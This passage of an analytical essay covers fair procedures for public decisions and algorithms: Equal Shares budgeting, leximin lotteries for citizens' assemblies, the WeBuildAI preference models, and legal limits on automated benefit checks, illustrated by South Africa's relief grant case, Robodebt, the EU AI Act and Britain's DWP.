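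In *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, Nelissen (2023) applied Equal Shares to 35 of the city's past neighbourhood votes. Amsterdam, which has not used the method, would have spent 17 to 21 percent of the money differently, depending on how the leftover budget was used. The proportion of voters who got none of the projects they voted for would have fallen from 6 percent to 3 or 4 percent, a reduction of about 70 people in a vote with 3,000 participants.

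Average satisfaction would have fallen slightly in Amsterdam, whereas in Wieliczka it rose from 1.47 to 1.61 funded projects per voter. One reason may be that Flis and colleagues count the funded projects that each voter supported, while Nelissen adds up the money spent on them. In the Amsterdam district of Geuzenveld-Slotermeer, Equal Shares would have replaced a fountain and a playground makeover, which together cost €147,000, with 14 smaller projects. By Nelissen's measure, someone who wanted the playground would lose €72,000 and someone who wanted karaoke would gain €7,500. Counted in projects, the first would lose one and the second would gain one. Neither measure captures utility, so the studies don't establish whether total welfare went up or down.

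The method is also harder to explain, as Nelissen notes. Under the usual rule, a project loses because it got too few votes, but under Equal Shares a project with many votes can lose because its supporters have already spent their shares. One project in Wieliczka cost 50,000 złoty, but its supporters had only 49,998 left after paying for more popular projects. Boehmer and colleagues point out that extra votes can make a losing project win only if they come from people who still have money left. A project can also win if some of its supporters stop voting for its rivals, so voters may have a reason to hide their support for a project that will win without them.

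People who receive an explanation of the method seem to like it. Yang and colleagues showed 180 students in Zurich two ways of spending an imaginary city budget, and after an explanation the students found the Equal Shares result fairer. But the students had nothing to lose, so the supporters of Amsterdam's fountain might have answered differently.

Winterthur in Switzerland and Assen in the Netherlands have since adopted the method. The University of Warsaw (2025) reports that Pruszków was the first place in Poland to adopt it for a whole citizens' budget, though Świecie appears to have done so earlier. Pabulib, a library of participatory budgeting data, lets anyone compare the official winners of many past votes with the winners under Equal Shares.

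### Lotteries for citizens' assemblies

A city can also ask a citizens' assembly, a panel of residents chosen partly by lot, to discuss a question and make recommendations. Organisers usually invite thousands of randomly selected households and pick the panel from the people who volunteer. Some groups volunteer much more than others, so organisers set quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education.

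Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of being selected. If 80 of 100 volunteers have degrees and five of the ten seats must go to people without one, each graduate has about a 6 percent chance and everyone else has a 25 percent chance. Some inequality is unavoidable, but when there are many quotas, filling the seats one at a time can leave people with certain combinations of characteristics with almost no chance.

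Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Algorithms for Selecting Citizens' Assemblies*, instead designed a lottery over complete panels, in which each panel that meets the quotas has a probability of winning. Their algorithm sets these probabilities by applying leximin to the volunteers' chances of a seat rather than their utilities, which makes the lowest chance as high as possible.

Suppose a two-person panel must have exactly one member with a degree and exactly one who trusts the council. The table compares leximin with drawing one person at random and then a partner who completes the quotas.

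| Volunteers | Number | One seat at a time | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No degree, trusts the council | 1 | 50% | 64% |
| Degree, distrusts the council | 9 | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Degree, trusts the council | 5 | 10% | 7.1% |
| No degree, distrusts the council | 5 | 10% | 7.1% |

The gains are much larger in real assemblies. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues found in data from ten of them that the earlier method usually gave some volunteers a chance of selection close to zero. For a panel of 110 people drawn from 1,727 volunteers, leximin raised the lowest chance from at most 0.03 percent to 2.6 percent. An equal lottery without quotas would have given everyone 6.4 percent. Organisers had already used the algorithm for more than 40 assemblies when the paper appeared.

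Leximin comes from the theory of distribution, where it is the egalitarian rule, but here it protects the people with the worst odds of a seat, who are not necessarily the worst-off in life. In the example, it helps nine graduates, while the quota gives people without degrees more seats. Quotas normally match each group's share of the population, which makes an assembly a proportional procedure. A city that wants to give benefit claimants extra weight has to reserve more than their proportional share of seats for them and defend that decision separately.

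Under leximin, volunteers can also raise their chances of selection by lying. If one of the five people without a degree who distrust the council says that she trusts it, her chance rises from 7 to 32 percent, and the chance of the honest volunteer in the first row falls by half. Organisers cannot check whether she is telling the truth. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2024) show in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* that leximin is highly vulnerable to such lies because it does not limit how high anyone's chance can be.

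Minimising the largest chance of selection removes most of the reward for lying but may leave some honest volunteers with no chance. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which penalises both very low and very high chances. In most of the real assemblies they examined, it made the lowest chance nearly as high as possible and the highest chance nearly as low as possible.

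### Models that vote on people's behalf

Assemblies can set general rules, but nobody can convene one for each of the thousands of decisions an agency makes every month. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to let people take part in every decision by modelling each participant's preferences and having the models vote. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteer drivers take surplus food from donors to organisations that serve people in need.

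The participants were donors, volunteers, staff and representatives of recipient organisations. They either wrote scoring rules or repeatedly chose between two possible recipients, and software learned from those choices what mattered to them. The factors included the length of the drive, the poverty of the area and the time since the last delivery. When a donation arrived, each person's model ranked the possible recipients. A Borda count combined the rankings, and a staff member saw the top-ranked organisations and made the decision.

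The participants also said how much weight each group should have. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46 percent, recipient organisations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. They gave the most influence to the staff, who knew the whole operation, rather than to the people with the most at stake. The families who ate the food had no group of their own.

An invented example shows how much the weights and the voting rule can matter. Each group's models agree on a ranking of three possible recipients:

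- Staff: pantry, school, shelter
- Recipient organisations: shelter, school, pantry
- Volunteers: school, pantry, shelter
- Donors: shelter, school, pantry

| Group weights | Most first places | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| The participants' weights | Pantry | School |
| Equal weights | Shelter | School |
| Half for recipient organisations, the rest shared equally | Shelter | Shelter |

The Borda count favours the school under the first two sets of weights because no group ranks it last. Another reason to use this rule is that a model's guess about someone's ranking is often slightly wrong. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proves that the Borda count is robust to such errors, while rules that follow the majority between each pair of options are not.

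On past donations, the WeBuildAI algorithm sent food to poorer areas than the staff had chosen, without requiring longer drives. Participants also considered the process fairer, and the project exposed inconsistencies in how staff made decisions. These results are encouraging, but the participants were a small group who had volunteered their time to a charity and broadly shared its aims. Claimants and taxpayers arguing about fraud checks may not agree so easily on how much weight each group should get. The models also reflect participants' views at the time they built them, so they miss later changes unless participants are asked again.

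### Choosing how to choose

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone who wants a system to follow society's views must first answer three questions: whose views count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. Designers can't leave these questions to the system, because it has no views to work with until someone has answered them. The same questions apply to every procedure described here.

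| Procedure | Who has standing | How it measures views | How it combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Adult residents | One choice each | Most votes |
| Votes weighted by stakes | Everyone affected | One choice each and an official estimate of stakes | Largest total weight |
| Equal Shares | Residents who vote | A list of supported projects | Equal shares of the budget |
| Citizens' assembly | Volunteers who fit the quotas | Discussion | The assembly's own voting rule |
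| WeBuildAI | Groups the organisers invite | A model of each participant | Weighted Borda count |

A town that disagrees about which of these procedures to use needs another procedure for choosing one, and perhaps a third for choosing the second. The procedure used to make the choice often determines the outcome. If the ten voters in the budget example decide by majority vote whether to adopt Equal Shares, the six who would lose a project can reject it. If the minority and the majority get four votes each, the result is a tie.

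One way to stop the regress is to appeal to a moral principle that doesn't depend on any vote, such as equal respect. Agreeing on that principle would not end the dispute between defenders of equal votes and Brighouse and Fleurbaey, because both sides start from it.

Another approach is to look for a voting rule that a group would keep over any alternative when using that same rule to decide. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call such a rule self-stable. Self-stability helps predict which rules will last, but it doesn't make them fair, since a rule that gives six people the whole budget may last because those six can defend it.

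The voters could also choose a procedure behind a veil of ignorance, before they know which side they will be on. Each of the ten would then have a 60 percent chance of belonging to the larger group. Counting votes gives each voter 1.2 funded projects on average, with a 40 percent risk of none, while Equal Shares guarantees each voter 1. Someone who maximises the average would choose vote counting, and someone who protects the worst-off would choose Equal Shares, so the disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls about outcomes also applies to the choice of procedure.

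Dietrich (2005), in *How to Reach Legitimate Decisions When the Procedure Is Controversial*, suggests that people may not need to agree on a procedure. Each person names the procedure they consider right, and the group adopts the outcome that the most people's chosen procedures would produce. Suppose 40 percent of a town favour majority rule, 35 percent favour votes weighted by stakes, and 25 percent favour a citizens' assembly. If majority rule would lead to a low threshold for fraud investigations and the other two procedures to a high one, the high threshold wins by 60 to 40, although no procedure has majority support.

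This is useful because it limits the argument to cases where the procedures lead to different results. But it still counts each person once, and someone who thinks people with more at stake should get more votes has no reason to accept that. It also takes for granted who belongs to the town.

None of these proposals ends the regress by argument alone, so in most places an elected council uses its authority to pick a procedure. It tries the procedure on something small and can change its mind. Wieliczka first used Equal Shares only for environmental projects, and Aarau tried it with 50,000 francs. The final decision still rests with the majority, but losing groups get another chance to argue their case, with evidence about how the procedure treated them. This does little for them if they have no power to reopen the question. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients could advise the city to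 stop Smart Check but could not force it to.

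## Legal limits, human review and appeals

Constitutions and equality laws limit what a majority can do to benefit claimants. Judges apply these laws regardless of how many people support the agency, so a single person with a good legal claim can sometimes stop a whole scheme. Four legal ideas matter most for public algorithms.

| Legal idea | What an agency may not do | Closest idea about fairness |
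|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Treat someone worse because of a protected characteristic | One standard for everyone |
| Disparate impact | Use a neutral-looking rule that burdens a protected group more, without a good enough justification | Statistical parity, with accuracy as a possible defence |
| Proportionality | Restrict a right more than a legitimate aim warrants | Weighing harms against gains |
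| Duty to give reasons | Decide against someone without explaining why | None, since it concerns the handling of a case and not the distribution of errors |

Equal treatment can conflict with equal error rates, because it normally forbids an agency from setting a different threshold for each ethnic group to equalise those rates.

To decide whether a measure is proportionate, a court checks whether it has a legitimate aim, helps to achieve it, goes no further than necessary and justifies the harm it does. This legal test is unrelated to giving groups influence in line with their size. In 2020 a court in The Hague applied the test to SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government databases to look for benefit fraud. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but struck down the legislation because nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked.

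Most lists of protected characteristics leave out poverty. Errors that fall only on poor people therefore breach neither equality standard unless they also burden a protected group more heavily, which they often do.

### American and British equality law

American federal policy now relies almost entirely on equal treatment. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a law does not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection merely because it burdens one race more than another, so claims of disparate impact rest on statutes and regulations. In a typical case, the plaintiff shows that a rule burdens a group disproportionately, and the defendant must then show that the rule is necessary for its purpose. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the purpose with less disparity. The tax audit simulations are an example of evidence for such an alternative, since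 using a different target uncovered more unpaid tax without selecting Black claimants more often.

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and required agencies to give such cases low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own rules applying the standard to organisations that receive federal money. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs may not sue under rules of this kind, so they can't take over enforcement. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote the standard into employment law in 1991. States also have their own civil rights laws.

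Supporters of the order argue that fear of lawsuits pushes organisations to balance their results by race, and that this is itself unequal treatment. Opponents reply that, without the standard, an agency can keep using a postcode that stands in for ethnicity unless someone can prove that it meant to discriminate.

British law prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination. The Public Sector Equality Duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, also requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using live facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court found a breach even though it had no clear evidence of such bias.

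The duty governs only how a public body reaches a decision, so a minister who studies a large gap in error rates and then keeps the model may have complied with it. Claimants could still sue for indirect discrimination, and the minister would then have to justify the gap.

### The EU AI Act and its start dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems that help authorities decide who gets essential public benefits as "high-risk". The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes tools that only flag applications for a human to investigate, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. Amsterdam's Smart Check would therefore probably count as high-risk. Software that matches people with suitable services and fills in their applications is not high-risk, provided it does not evaluate their eligibility. A search for people who are entitled to assistance but never applied could be classified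 either way.

Under the EU AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must assess how such a system could affect fundamental rights before they use it, under the provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*. Systems used to decide on benefits count as high-risk partly because applicants typically depend on those benefits and are in a vulnerable position towards the authorities, according to a recital on the same law firm's site. That reason concerns people with little to fall back on, but the Act does not specify which fairness measure an agency must meet.

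None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. They were due to start in August, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready.

| System for public benefits | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| First in use on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Already in use, then significantly redesigned | From the redesign, and by 2 August 2030 at the latest |
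| Already in use and not significantly redesigned | By 2 August 2030 |

An agency that launches a model in November 2027 and leaves its design alone therefore gets more than two and a half extra years.

Since July 2026, agencies have been allowed to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias in the systems they use, if no other data would do and they follow strict safeguards. This removes an obstacle to audits like the one Amsterdam carried out by nationality, but it does not require agencies to conduct them.

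The Act also does not cover software that only executes rules written by people. Two governments have used fairly simple rules like these to exclude or pursue very large numbers of people.

### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who cannot support themselves. It pays R370 a month, about $23. People apply online. Every month the social security agency, SASSA, checks applicants against government databases and asks banks whether more than R624 has come into the applicants' accounts.

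In January 2025 the High Court held both checks unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). Judge Twala found that the databases were out of date and still listed, for example, people who had left student aid or unemployment insurance. The state expected applicants to get its own records corrected. The bank check treated every deposit as income. If seven households each gave a woman R100 to buy food in bulk, the R700 would count as her income and she would lose that month's grant. Twala ruled that income means money a person receives regularly from work or investments.

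He did not reject means testing. He accepted that a programme of this size carries a huge risk of abuse, and he let SASSA keep asking applicants what other money they received. He objected that the state knew its checks excluded eligible people and kept using those checks to save money. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley, in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), likewise concludes that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring.

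Many people miss out on the grant, though it is hard to say how many of them the checks exclude. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify, and the grant reaches fewer than half that number. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when new rules took effect in April 2022, but those rules also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350. According to Twala, the organisations that brought the case relied on a 2021 research estimate that the system wrongly rejected 35 percent of eligible claimants, about 4.5 million people, because its unemployment data were at least a year old.

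Twala ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the grant progressively and increase the income limit as living costs rise, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. He also required SASSA to let people submit new evidence when they appeal, as the law firm Fasken (2025) explains.

Twala himself gave the government leave to appeal, citing the case's complexity and seriousness, allAfrica reported. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the appeal on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). At the hearing, the R624 limit was still in force and the state was still defending online-only applications. The government has extended the grant until March 2028 but has put on hold the policy meant to replace it until the court decides. By November 2026, someone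 whom SASSA had wrongly refused every month since the case began in July 2023 would have missed about R15,000.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used averaged income to claim debts from welfare recipients. The agency divided a person's yearly income from tax office records by 26 and compared the result with the income she had reported each fortnight.

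Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The calculation averaged her earnings over the whole year, so it assigned her A$1,000 of income for each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. If every dollar earned reduced the benefit by 50 cents, the calculation would show a debt of A$6,500, although she owed nothing.

Entitlement depended on what people actually earned each fortnight, so an average could not prove a debt. Recipients who disagreed had to find payslips that were sometimes years old. The same rule applied to everyone, and it gave the right answer for people with steady wages. Its errors fell on people with casual or seasonal work, a group that an audit by sex or ethnicity might have missed.

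In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was not valid. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

The agency had no right to claim a debt from anyone on this evidence, so spreading the errors evenly across groups would not have made the scheme lawful.

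### The British benefits department's models

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has a legal basis for checking claims, so the dispute is about which claimants its errors affect. In February 2024 it analysed the model that scores requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. It found statistically significant disparities for age, disability, marital status and nationality, which were all the characteristics it examined. It did not examine race, sex or religion. The department still judged that continuing to use the model was reasonable and proportionate, partly because staff make the final decision.

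A gap is statistically significant if chance is unlikely to explain it, even if the gap is small. A model that scores almost a million requests a year can produce significant gaps that hardly matter as well as serious ones. When the department released its analysis to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, it withheld which groups fared worse, so readers could not check the conclusion.

The department's experience with housing benefit shows why early results need follow-up. In a pilot, 64 percent of the claims its tool marked as high-risk turned out to be wrong, but that fell to about a third after the tool went into wider use.

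In November 2026 the department described a live test of a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review. The equality duty covers the test as well as any later expansion. To show that it has met the duty, the department could publish the size of each gap and the number of people in each group. It could also review a random sample of the claims the model did not pick to find out what the model misses.

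### What human review can repair

A human reviewer can learn facts missing from the data, such as that a R700 deposit belongs to seven households. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026) argue in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* that South African grant checks without human review misread the finances of people who depend on informal work.

Staff sometimes correct a model's mistakes. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Call screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

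In other offices, review is close to a formality. Polish job centres used an automated profile to decide what help unemployed people could get, and staff changed the result in only about 0.6 percent of cases. The Polish digital rights group Panoptykon reported that staff lacked time and worried about how their supervisors would react, so the low rate may not mean that the profiles were excellent.

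A reviewer needs enough time, evidence beyond the score, and the freedom to disagree with the score. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials could not see which information had produced a family's score. But when reviewers have discretion, their own biases can affect decisions, as Amsterdam found when it tested its caseworkers.

South Africa's government says it cannot afford such review. Its lawyer told the appeal court that replacing automated processing with human decisions for the 15 million people on the system would cause "administrative paralysis". If each monthly check took five minutes, the checks would occupy more than 8,000 full-time staff. But SASSA could go on approving people automatically and have staff review only the people a check is about to exclude. It could reduce the work further by starting with people who already receive the grant.

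Even excellent reviewers see only the cases that reach them. They can't help someone who never applied because she has no phone.

### Who appeals

Appeals can correct only the wrong decisions that people challenge. In Medicare Advantage, the part of America's public health insurance that private insurers run, patients and doctors appealed 11.7 percent of refusals to authorise treatment in 2023, according to the health research organisation KFF. Of those appeals, 81.7 percent at least partly succeeded, so appeals changed fewer than a tenth of all refusals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the high success rate does not show that most of the other refusals were wrong.

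Appeals can also create a gap between groups even when the model's error rates are equal. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses benefits to 1,000 people in each of two groups with the same number of eligible applicants. In the first group, 40 percent appeal, because they have savings to live on and a relative who understands the rules. In the second, 10 percent appeal. If every appeal succeeds, 600 people in the first group and 900 in the second are still without their benefits. An audit of the model's error rates would miss this gap.

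Some appeals can't correct much, even for the people who bring them. South Africa's rules barred new evidence in appeals over the relief grant, so an appeal mostly repeated the original check on the same information. The government's lawyer told the appeal court that people wrongly excluded by outdated records could have those records corrected on appeal. That claim is hard to reconcile with the government's earlier concession in the High Court that appellants could not submit further evidence.

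Robodebt shows how an agency can lose appeals without changing its practice. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. The agency accepted these rulings for the people concerned, but it neither challenged them in a higher court nor stopped averaging. The tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level, so other recipients could not rely on them, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

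An appeal corrects one case but does not change the overall distribution of errors unless someone looks for the cause. An agency could look for it by examining a sample of successful appeals, and could then reopen similar cases without waiting for complaints. Promising a right to appeal is a poor substitute for this work. In the British survey of claimants and non-claimants, such a promise did not change people's preferences about AI decisions.

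### Judges and elected governments

A lawsuit against the rule itself can help people who never appealed, but it gives judges power over choices that voters normally make. South Africa's Treasury told the appeal court that expanding a grant could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year, which would have to come from other priorities, and that the High Court had neglected the separation of powers. Judges hear at length from people who might receive a grant but very little from the patients or pupils whose services might lose the money.

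The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes a more general objection. People disagree in good faith about what rights require, and when judges disagree, they too decide by majority vote. On his view, a court still uses majority rule, but within a much smaller, unelected group.

The best-known reply comes from the legal scholar John Hart Ely, who argued in 1980 that courts should step in where the political process fails people who are shut out of it or whom the majority persistently disregards. Migrants without a vote clearly fit this description. The South African case fits less well, because 18.3 million poor adults are a large part of the electorate, but they may still have little influence over a technical rule about bank deposits that few voters have heard of.

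Jason Brickhill, who represents the grant's challengers, said instead that a government that wants fewer recipients should openly change who qualifies, rather than rely on application barriers and faulty databases to keep people out. If he is right, elected politicians could still decide who qualifies after a ruling against the checks, but they would have to defend their decision in public.

That argument is strong against the checks but does not apply to the order to raise the grant, which limits how elected politicians may spend money. Twala tried to keep the two issues separate. He declined to set the amount and relied on the constitution, which requires the state to widen access to social assistance within its available resources. But even the ruling on the checks affects the budget. Paying R370 a month to 8.5 million people costs about R38 billion a year, while paying everyone the government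 thinks is poor enough to qualify would cost about R81 billion.
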